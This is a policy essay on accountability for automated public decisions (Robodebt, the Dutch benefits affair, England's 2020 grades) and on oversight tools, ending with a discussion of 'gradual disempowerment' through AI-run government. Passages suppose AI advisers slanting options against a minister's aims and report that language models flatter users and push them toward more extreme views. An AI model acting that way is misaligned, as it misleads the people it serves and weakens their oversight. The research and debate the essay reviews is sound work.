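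Nobody is facing prosecution as a result of the royal commission's six referrals to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that Wilson and another official, Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison.

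### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must pay part of the fees themselves. The tax office, which runs the benefit, treated this condition as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to repay the whole €10,000.

From 2013 a software model scored applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then made the decisions themselves, applying the harsh rule. A fairer model would have changed which parents had to produce their receipts, but officials would still have applied that rule to a parent who had lost one.

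In 2014 the tax office stopped paying hundreds of parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven that it suspected of fraud. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took up their cases. In early 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax office, advised it to compensate these parents, but managers set her advice aside. That August the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation. Parents who went to court did no better, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

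By then two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, were pressing ministers for documents, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws were publishing what they found. The junior minister responsible resigned that December. A year later a parliamentary committee, which had questioned ministers and officials under oath, blamed the tax office, ministers, parliament and the courts in a report called *Unprecedented Injustice*. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. Earlier that month, prosecutors had decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax office.

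The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000 and has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, but the true number is in doubt. At least 20,000 parents received this money although they were not victims, according to an NRC investigation described in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). These mistaken payments would total at least €600 million, which the government will not try to recover. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about the mistake, as others had ignored Palmen's, and it delayed help for actual victims.

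Palmen, now the minister in charge of redress, wants every parent entitled to additional compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027. The foundation handling many of these claims completes about 300 a month but needs to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). A bill sent to parliament in October sets clearer steps and deadlines (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

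Some of the harm reached children. The authorities took some children of affected parents into care, and a promised review of those cases will not go ahead for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state was liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

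### England's 2020 A-level grades

The British government cancelled the 2020 school exams because of the pandemic and told Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to find another way to award grades. For A-levels, which largely decide university places, Ofqual asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. Teachers' estimates tend to be generous, so Ofqual then used a statistical model to keep the results in line with earlier years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) calls this model the direct centre-level performance approach, where a "centre" is a school or college.

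For most classes, the model started with the grades that students at the same school had achieved in the subject in recent years. It then adjusted them for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams. If every student had earlier results, the share of the class receiving a particular grade was roughly

c + (q − p)

where c is the school's past share of that grade, q is the share its current students' earlier results would predict, and p is the share that past students' earlier results would have predicted. Suppose that 10 per cent of a school's chemistry students used to get an A, and that the predictions are 14 per cent for this year's class and 12 per cent for its predecessors. The model awards an A to 10 + (14 − 12), or 12 per cent. In a class of 25 that is three students. If the teachers had given five students an A, the fourth and fifth in the ranking would now get a B, however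 well they might have done in an exam.

The grading model could be about right for a class and wrong for individual students in it. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* concludes that the UK's exam regulators were highly confident that models could predict individual grades, and did not fully communicate the uncertainty. Ofqual relied more on teachers' estimates in small classes, which are common in private schools.

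When students received their results on 13 August, they learned that the model had lowered almost 40 per cent of teachers' assessments, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Many concluded that it had penalised poorer students, but in Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) the adjustments are similar across social groups. Better-off students lost more of the top grades, and poorer students lost more at the lower end. The Office for Statistics Regulation thinks the perception of unfairness was still a key cause of the anger.

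The exam board OCR had warned the government that the model was producing strange results, but Ofqual assured ministers that appeals would correct them. The day after students received their grades, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked for a review of the models. Students protested and began legal action. On 15 August the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, promised "no U-turn, no change". Two days later he and Ofqual replaced the calculated grades with the teachers' estimates, though students whose calculated grade was higher could keep it. The share of top grades rose from 25 per cent the year before to about 38 per cent.

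Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm" for the 2020 exam grading failure in England. Ofqual's chief regulator and the education department's most senior official both left their posts within two weeks. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, stayed for another year, and blaming the algorithm may have helped him do so.

### Why the grading model fell so quickly

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | A-level grades |
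|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Government lawyers, 2014 | The parents' lawyer, 2014 | An exam board, summer 2020 |
| End of the disputed method | November 2019 | October 2019 | August 2020 |
| How people learned of the decision | Separate letters over several years | Separate letters over several years | All on the same morning |
| Whether they could spot the error | Rarely, as notices did not show the calculation | Rarely, as the tax office gave few reasons | Often, by comparing the grade with their teachers' estimate |
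| Cost to the public budget of giving way | High | High | Low |
| What ended it | Federal Court cases | A change in the highest court's rulings, after political pressure | Protest, after Scotland had given way |

By January 2017, the many people affected by Robodebt had press coverage and organised allies, and ministers were defending the scheme by name. It still ran for almost three more years. The main change in 2019 was a court case that the government expected to lose.

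The public inquiries came too late to end either benefit system. The Australian government had abandoned averaging almost three years before the royal commission began, and the Dutch court had rejected the all-or-nothing rule before the parliamentary hearings. The inquiries helped settle who was to blame, and one led to more compensation while the other brought down a government. But a person receiving a false debt today would need a court or tribunal that can stop the whole practice, not just cancel one debt.

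Public sympathy probably mattered too. Both benefit systems treated people as suspected cheats, which made their complaints easier to dismiss, while nobody had accused the A-level students of anything. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", although the royal commission later heard that welfare fraud was minuscule. A person who has lost her payslips may also think the debt could be real, which makes her unlikely to call a newspaper.

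Money and time seem at least as important. Replacing the grades required no refunds, and the teachers' estimates were already on file. University places were filling up, so ministers could not wait for the anger to fade. Scotland had made the same reversal on 11 August, which showed it was possible. Ending Robodebt meant giving up planned savings and refunding money already collected. Three cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because the exam students had nearly all the advantages.

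### Votes and trust

Two months after Rutte resigned over the benefits affair, his party, the VVD, came first again in the March 2021 election. It won 34 of the 150 seats, one more than in 2017. The four parties in his coalition together rose from 76 seats to 78 and later formed the next government. Leijten's Socialist Party, which had helped to expose the affair, fell from 14 seats to 9. Turnout fell from about 82 to 79 per cent.

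The pandemic dominated that election, so the coalition may have lost votes over the affair but gained votes for other reasons. It was also hard for voters to know whom to punish, because the Labour Party, by then in opposition, had been in government when many of the wrongful decisions were made, and its leader had also resigned over the affair. Some voters instead rewarded Omtzigt, who received more than 340,000 personal votes. In 2023 a new party he had founded to campaign for better government won 20 seats, but it lost all of them two years later.

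Australian voters re-elected the government responsible for Robodebt in May 2019, more than two years after the first wave of publicity. They removed it in 2022, when the scheme was one issue among many. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, argues that Robodebt made people less willing to trust or deal with government services. This is plausible, but the election results don't show whether it is true. Researchers could compare people who received a false debt with similar people whose files the department had not yet reached, and ask both groups about their trust in government services and whether they think government responds to people like them (external efficacy).

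English ministers became more wary of algorithms, at least in public. When they cancelled exams again in 2021, Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, said he would trust "teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation worries that other public bodies will avoid useful models for fear of a similar backlash.

### Failures that drew less attention

These three cases are well known because they became scandals, so they are a poor guide to how often automated systems fail or how often the public finds out. One failure that drew less attention began in 2013, when the American state of Michigan introduced software called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. It spread people's pay evenly over three months, much as Robodebt later spread pay over a year, and treated the resulting mismatches as fraud. People had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times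 the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. Officials reviewed about 22,000 of the fraud decisions the software had made by itself and found that 93 per cent were wrong.

Michigan stopped these fully automatic decisions in 2015 and settled a class action for $20 million in 2022. Lawyers and local journalists followed the case closely, but it never became a national scandal or brought down a government. The victims were tens of thousands of people who had lost their jobs, and the poisoning of Flint's water supply soon overshadowed their case. Australian officials were designing Robodebt while MiDAS was still making the same kind of error.

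Smaller harms can attract even less notice. In Britain, roughly two-thirds of the housing benefit claims that software flagged for checks were correct, which led to about 200,000 unnecessary investigations over three years. Each check took some of a claimant's time and caused some worry, and few claimants had reason to suspect that software had chosen them. The figures came out in June 2024, less than two weeks before a general election, but played almost no part in the campaign, although accepting two needless checks for every justified one is a political choice.

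## Keeping delegated bodies accountable

The Australian and Dutch inquiries made officials explain themselves, but only after years of harm. Governments also have ways to hold delegated bodies accountable before a scandal occurs, though most are only partly effective.

### What counts as accountability

The usual definition of accountability, from Mark Bovens, has three steps: a body explains its conduct to a forum (such as a parliament, a court or an auditor), the forum questions and judges that conduct, and the body may face consequences.

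This definition, which Bovens sets out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), excludes several things often called accountability. A department that publishes its data online is transparent, but nobody has to examine the data. Consultation is also excluded, because it comes before a decision and accountability comes after. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, since otherwise the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman who cannot punish an agency may still persuade parliament to press a minister.

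The later steps depend on the first. For example, a senior official misled the Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt, which then failed to stop the scheme.

### Tucker's principles for delegation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, worries that voters can remove a government they dislike but not a regulator. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* (The Regulatory Review), he rejects the usual defence of delegation, that regulators know more than politicians, because experts could publish their advice and leave elected politicians to decide. He thinks a government should protect a body from politics only when it needs to make a lasting promise that people will believe, such as a promise to keep inflation low.

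His book *Unelected Power* sets seven conditions for creating such a body, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. In summary:

1. Legislators can specify the goal.
2. The public's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost.
3. Politicians would struggle to keep a promise to stick to the policy.
4. The body's tools should work, and outside experts can judge its performance.
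5. The body will not make big choices about values, political power or who gains and who loses.
6. The legislature is able to oversee both the body and the law that created it.
7. Society can reward officials with enough esteem to make them want to reach the goal.

The first condition matters most for accountability, because a forum needs a standard to judge by. Anyone can check whether inflation was 2 per cent. But the US Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to act in "the public convenience, interest, or necessity", and a commissioner could defend almost any decision in those terms. A clear goal also limits what a government can achieve by appointing allies. Tucker (2018), in slides on *Unelected Power*, gives the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must protect investors, keep markets orderly and help companies raise capital. Congress did not rank these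 aims, so a new chair can favour the third without a change in the law.

Tucker also wants committees to make decisions, with one vote for each member. Members should serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to fill a committee with allies. When members disagree in public, politicians and journalists learn what to ask about. An agency should also publish the principles it will follow and enough data for others to check its forecasts.

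Publishing reasons works less well in some fields, such as bank supervision. Supervisors keep most of what they know about individual banks confidential, so outsiders often cannot judge the supervisors' work until a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it incompatible with democratic values.

### Whether hearings change conduct

Four times a year, the president of the European Central Bank answers questions from members of the European Parliament in a session called the Monetary Dialogue. This covers the first two steps, but the Parliament cannot sanction the bank.

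Members may not always use the sessions to judge monetary policy. *Ideology and monetary policy* (2022) analysed the tone of more than 1,900 speeches by members of 128 parties between 1999 and 2019. Tone depended more on a party's position on European integration than on whether it was left-wing or right-wing. One might expect left and right to disagree more than this about interest rates, so some members were perhaps using the bank to talk about the EU. Ferrara, Masciandaro and colleagues point out in *Political Voice on Monetary Policy* that earlier research had largely ignored what politicians say to central banks.

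Better evidence on whether hearings change anything comes from the US Congress, which can cut an agency's budget or rewrite its powers. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Brian Feinstein examined more than 14,000 "infractions", meaning agency actions that could have led to a hearing. Infractions that led to a hearing were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. If 50 out of 100 infractions would otherwise recur, holding hearings on all 100 would prevent about nine of those recurrences.

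However, committees choose which faults to pursue. Feinstein found that they were most likely to hold hearings when the threat of new legislation was credible, which is also when an agency has most reason to change. The estimate may therefore be a poor guide to the influence of a parliament that cannot make such a threat. It would be a mistake to expect the Monetary Dialogue to have a similar effect on the ECB.

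Few other studies have tried to measure this. In slides published by the Levin Center (2023), Ban and Hill explain that it is hard to compare what a legislature wants with what an agency delivers, especially when legislators disagree. They propose counting improper payments, because politicians of all parties can agree that an agency should not pay the wrong person. This measure would work better for a benefits office than for a central bank.

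Jung and colleagues suggest that public accountability helps explain why central bank independence works better in democracies. But they compared political systems without measuring hearings, so the difference could also come from other features of democracies, such as a free press and courts that ministers obey.

### Review by the courts

Through judicial review, a court can demand reasons for a decision, test them and cancel the decision. It can also stop a whole practice. In 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases to flag possible welfare fraud, partly because outsiders could not check how its risk model worked.

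Judges decide only whether a decision was lawful, and a lawful decision can still be unwise or unpopular. They also have to wait for someone to sue. Robodebt lasted as long as it did partly because the government avoided the cases that might have ended it.

Tucker would vary how closely judges review agencies' decisions. If an agency meets his principles and no basic rights are at stake, judges should overturn only unreasonable decisions. If it falls short and basic rights are at stake, they should examine the merits of the decision and whether it went further than necessary. He doesn't want judges to make up for vague laws by setting policy themselves. He thinks American judges, whom voters cannot remove either, did this when they adopted a new economic approach to competition law.

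### Dismissal and the rulings of June 2026

Dismissal is the most direct consequence an official can face. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about when a president may dismiss officials.

The first concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and by law a president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired its two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of these grounds, saying instead that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, barred presidents from firing FTC commissioners for such reasons.

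In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the court overruled that precedent by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it. He considered the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies all executive. The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will, including the regulators of energy and nuclear power.

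The second case concerned Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, whom Trump tried to fire over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denies. No president had fired a governor in the central bank's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the court voted five to four to let her stay while she challenges the dismissal. It held that a president needs a substantial reason to remove a governor, must first give her notice and a chance to reply, and cannot prevent a court from reviewing the decision. The lower courts still have to establish the facts and decide whether there is cause to remove Cook, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

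Roberts justified treating the Federal Reserve differently by comparing it to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept largely free of presidential control. Justice Barrett, who had joined the majority against Slaughter, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. The dissenters in the FTC case asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule.

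### Whether the rulings restore democratic control

Roberts made a democratic argument for presidential control. He wrote that spreading power among officials also spreads responsibility. Under a single president, voters know whom to blame "and whom to fire". If a president can dismiss every commissioner, he has less excuse to blame them. Roberts added that commissions were never free of politics, because protecting them from the president left them more dependent on Congress. Voters elect Congress too, so part of the dispute is about which elected branch should control the commissions.

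Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that presidents already had considerable influence. They usually chose the chair, could use the budget process to affect policy, and could remove a commissioner who neglected her duties. The FTC's priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next. She argued that the ruling adds little democratic control and removes a check, since a president could now use a regulator against political enemies or to favour allies. Congress required many commissions to include members of both parties, but a president can now defeat that rule by firing the other party's members.

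Elections are a weak way to control decisions like these. An American voter has one vote every four years to judge a president on mergers, nuclear safety, faulty toys, taxes and war. A second-term president will not face the voters again, although his party will. Before the ruling, voters had even less direct control over the FTC, but more protection from a president who might use the agency for his own benefit.

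The two rulings look quite different under Bovens's three steps. After *Slaughter*, a president can impose the final consequence without asking for an explanation or giving one. Losing minority commissioners may also reduce public explanation, because they are the most likely to publish a dissent. *Cook* makes the president himself accountable for a dismissal, since he has to state a reason, hear the reply and risk losing in court.

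Tucker's principles support neither side completely. Congress asked the FTC to prevent "unfair or deceptive" practices, a goal too vague to meet his first condition, so he would not fully protect the agency from politics. But he wants legislators to decide how much protection each body needs. He also thinks that when the SEC works to keep the financial system stable, it needs as much independence as a central bank. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot provide that independence.

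Congress could still take powers back from a commission, refuse to confirm nominees, or require votes from members of both parties before a commission acts, according to the Congressional Research Service. Justice Gorsuch warned that a president would probably veto a law that reduced his control over regulation, so Congress might need two-thirds majorities. Public opinion may also help protect the Federal Reserve, since the prospect of presidential control makes Americans more supportive of its independence.

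### Legal safeguards for automated decisions

To hold anyone accountable for an automated decision, a forum has to reach the people who bought, designed or ran the system. Two European laws are meant to help.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The important exception for public bodies allows a national law to authorise such decisions if it specifies suitable safeguards. The regulation expressly guarantees human review when a decision rests on a contract or on consent, but not when it rests on a national law.

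Having an official approve the result does not necessarily exempt a public body from these rules. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits official who nearly always accepts a computer's proposal may not count as the decision-maker. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

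The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that assess benefit claims or grade exams. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year.

| Date | Main rules for public bodies |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | GDPR limits on fully automated decisions, and impact assessments for risky uses of data |
| February 2025 | AI Act bans on some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring |
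| August 2026 | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot |
| December 2027 | High-risk systems: trained human overseers, notice to those affected, a right to an explanation, impact assessments and registration |
| August 2030 | The same duties for high-risk systems that public authorities already used and have not substantially changed |

The AI Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a European version of Robodebt would probably fall outside it, though the GDPR would apply. The Dutch model that scored parents for risk would much more clearly fall under the Act.

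Public registers are supposed to tell people that an algorithmic system exists. The Netherlands has had a national register since 2022. Britain made entries compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but in November the *Guardian* reported that no department had added any since the requirement began. Departments have since published dozens. A register can only help people who think to look, and the EU's AI Act will keep entries on policing and migration out of public view.

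In an impact assessment, a public body considers what harm a system might do before using it. Canada has required one for many automated federal decisions since 2020. Officials answer a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels, and at the top two a person has to make the final decision. Officials must also publish the result. The process makes them think about harms early, but the department that wants the system fills in the form, and answers that indicate less risk let it automate more.

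Data protection authorities can penalize public bodies. In 2021, the Dutch authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for discriminating in its handling of childcare benefits. Because the tax office is part of the state, the fine moved public money from one budget to another, and no official personally paid anything.

### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Lawmakers rely heavily on human review, so it matters whether reviewers notice when software is wrong. Many expected officials to trust a computer more than they would a colleague, a tendency called automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), with three experiments in the Netherlands about teachers' contracts. Participants received the same advice, some from an algorithm and others from a human expert.

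Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias among 605 people in the first experiment, 904 in the second or 1,345 civil servants in the third. But participants in the second experiment were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants, who took part soon after the childcare benefits affair, did not show this pattern. The researchers suspect that the affair had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade as people forget the affair.

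A larger test of professionals, published in 2025, was less encouraging. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 people who worked in hiring or lending in Germany and Italy to make decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

Reviewers sometimes do better in their own jobs than in experiments. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a fault that made software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, miscalculate risk scores for some reports of child neglect. They found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. These workers had other information about each family, whereas people in experiments often have little besides the advice.

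Even a reviewer who catches many errors can add new ones. Let e be the share of automated decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and w the share of right decisions that they wrongly reverse. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose reviewers check all of 10,000 decisions, correct 40 per cent of the errors and reverse 2 per cent of the right decisions.

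| | Software wrong 5% of the time | Software wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 200 | 40 |
| Right decisions reversed | 190 | 198 |
| Errors after review | 490 | 258 |

The same reviewers barely change the number of errors from the weaker system but more than double those from the better one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern when they combined 106 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were the better performers and worsen them when the AI was. As AI systems improve, routine approval by a person will therefore become a weaker safeguard.

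People who appeal a decision are more likely than others to have received a wrong one, so a reviewer who hears appeals sees more errors to correct. But appeals correct only one case at a time, as with Robodebt, so an appeals office would do more good if it had to report repeated errors to someone with the power to suspend the system.

### Audits and evaluators inside AI companies

Auditors can look for recurring problems without waiting for complaints. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The court could question officials and publish its findings, but acting on them was up to ministers and parliament.

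A government that buys an AI model from a large company may also need to know how that company tested it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. The evaluators can see material that outsiders cannot, and can ask informed questions.

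Bank examiners, however, work for the state, and their agency can order a bank to change. METR works at Anthropic by agreement and has no such power. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. That November, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, from which the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The arrangement covers the risks of Anthropic's models, not whether a ministry uses one fairly to decide benefit claims.

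### The missing steps

Combining these tools can fill some of the gaps, as when a parliament acts on an auditor's report. The table shows the gaps each tool leaves when nobody follows up on it.

| Tool | Step left out |
|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | All three, though it gives a forum a standard to judge by |
| Published reasons | Questioning and consequences |
| ECB's Monetary Dialogue | Consequences |
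| Hearings in the US Congress | None in principle, but consequences need a credible threat to change the law or budget |
| Judicial review | None on whether a decision was lawful, but all three on whether it was wise |
| Dismissal at will | Explanation and questioning |
| Dismissal for cause, as in *Cook* | None, but only serious misconduct is likely to count |
| Public register | Questioning and consequences, and often much of the explanation |
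| Impact assessment | Usually questioning and consequences, and any account of what happened later |
| Human review of a decision | Consequences for whoever designed or bought the system |
| Public audit | Consequences, unless ministers or parliament act |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Consequences beyond bad publicity, and part of the public explanation |

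## Whether participation could continue without influence under AI-run government

Courts, auditors and parliaments can hold delegated bodies accountable only while governments heed them. Governments do so partly because they depend on the public for money and work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence and leave people with little control over the state, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. People might keep voting and answering consultations with less and less effect on what governments do.

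Applied to the state, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. States respond to citizens partly because they need their taxes, work and cooperation.
2. AI will reduce that need by replacing most human work.
3. Officials will come to rely on AI to advise on, draft and apply the law.
4. Elections, courts and protest will not be strong enough to make up for the lost dependence.

### Whether states respond because they need people

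In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in roughly half of all tax revenue. If a tenth of the workforce went on strike for a year, a government that got half its revenue from people's work would lose 5 per cent of its revenue, compared with 1 per cent if work supplied only a tenth. Strikes also stop trains and close schools, and AI would weaken that threat too. It would also leave fewer officials who could refuse an unlawful order or leak it.

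States that live on oil, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their money without taxing people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states neglect their people because they have no incentive to look after them, and that states living on AI taxes would do the same. Its examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where it claims most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have long spent oil money on public jobs, subsidies and health care. But people there cannot vote out their rulers, which suggests that a state could keep people comfortable while ignoring what they want.

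Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so Norway does not show what would happen if the state no longer needed their work.

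The link between taxes and influence is already loose. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the people with the most political influence are often those who do not pay their fair share of tax. Retired people do little paid work, yet parties compete to protect their pensions because they vote. Elections therefore give people some power that does not depend on their economic value, but that power may not last on its own. A government that refused to leave office today would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient officials. If AI weakened all three threats, respect for an election result would depend more on law and habit.

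### How reliance on AI could weaken a vote

Suppose a minister wins office after promising to relax the checks on welfare claims. She asks for options, and an AI system drafts three, all of which keep the strict checks and change only the letters that claimants receive. She chooses one. Nobody has disobeyed her, but the people who voted for looser checks have gained almost nothing.

Relying on AI does not always have this effect. A system that faithfully followed the minister's aims might carry out her promise better than civil servants who disliked it. The third premise therefore supports the conclusion only if the advice is slanted or serves someone other than the voters, and nobody corrects it.

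*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that if AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the aims people give them, it is hard to see why the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would lose control. The notes put the chance that everyone loses power despite aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but voters have little reason to feel reassured, because they could lose their influence to a small group of people just as easily as to software.

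Another objection is that people would still own companies and shares, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned and distribute it. These payments might keep everyone fed, but people who live on them would depend on whoever sets them. The paper on token taxes, which are taxes on the units of text that AI models process, argues that governments should pass them early, while they still have an incentive to do so.

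Another objection is that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Better results are a benefit, but someone still has to choose the aims. One proposal is to give each person an AI that represents their political interests, which could fix many problems of oversight. Millions of these assistants might still struggle to agree on common demands, while a ministry or a large company can act as a single body.

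A gradual problem gives people time to respond only if they can still reverse course after experienced staff have left. Suppose a department handles 100,000 claims a week and has cut its caseworkers from 2,000 to 200, each of whom can decide 50 claims a week. If a minister suspends the software, the remaining staff can decide 10,000 claims a week, and the backlog grows by 90,000 every week. Independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed procedures would reduce this disruption, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, but a government has to pay for them before it needs them.

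### What past delegation can predict

Two findings from earlier forms of delegation probably apply to AI. People who saw that lenders or treaties limited their government tended to feel it listened to them less, although the effect on turnout varied between studies. Responsibility also became harder to trace when several bodies shared a decision, as in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. AI agents could make this worse. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) warn of "responsibility gaps", harmful actions for which no agent is accountable.

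Four differences make it risky to predict the size of any effect from those earlier cases.

| Difference | Why earlier findings may not apply |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Voters who lost control of interest rates could still choose between parties on schools and pensions. AI could affect all of these at once |
| Speed | Central bank reforms spread over decades. A software update can change decisions in every office overnight |
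| Reasons | People could read the terms of a bailout and object to them. A slant in a model's advice may show up only across thousands of decisions |
| Reversal | A new majority can often repeal a fiscal rule. It cannot quickly replace expertise that a department has lost |

Breadth matters even if AI takes over no single field completely. The B in the calculus of voting, the benefit a voter expects if her side wins, can be split by policy area:

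B = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where w is how much she would gain in each policy area if her side had full control, and s is the share of that gain the winner can still deliver. If there are ten equally important areas and the winner controls all of them, B is 1. Giving one area entirely to an independent body reduces B to 0.9. If AI left the winner able to deliver only 70 per cent of the gain in each area, B would fall to 0.7, although politicians would still formally control everything. No law would mark the change either, so researchers would have no date before and after which to compare voters.

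Since B has little direct effect on turnout, people could keep voting out of duty or habit even as B fell. Steady turnout would therefore be poor evidence that votes still mattered.

### How AI could make participation better

*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) agrees that much participation today is thin and performative, but attributes this to a lack of time. It argues that Athenian citizens could govern themselves because they had the time, and that modern voters elect representatives partly because they have jobs. If AI did more of the work, people could spend more time on politics, provided they could understand the tools they used. The paper shares the forecast in Kulveit and colleagues' second premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. More free time would help people form opinions, but it would not oblige a government to act on them.

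*Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) makes a more practical proposal, which is to use AI to help many more people deliberate. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, and even well-funded deliberative polls rarely include more than a few hundred people, because they need venues, trained facilitators and payments to participants. Software could prompt people to think through their views, summarise thousands of contributions and keep discussions civil, at little extra cost for each new participant. It could also translate for people who do not speak the main language.

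Some parts of such systems have worked in experiments. In one, a model suggested politer wording during political arguments, and people understood each other better without changing their views on policy. In another, a model asked people to explain their reasons but gave them no new information, and their positions became less extreme. Enríquez and colleagues stress that these results come from carefully designed settings and do not show that the systems work reliably elsewhere.

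Enríquez and colleagues also give several warnings about language models. Models tend to agree with their users, and experiments have found that such flattery makes people more extreme and more certain in their views. People also see an AI that agrees with them as unbiased. Models reflect some cultures better than others, and their summaries underrepresent minority opinions and can change with the order of the contributions. People who let a model form their opinions may become less able to reason for themselves. For these reasons, the researchers would keep language models at a distance from formal decisions.

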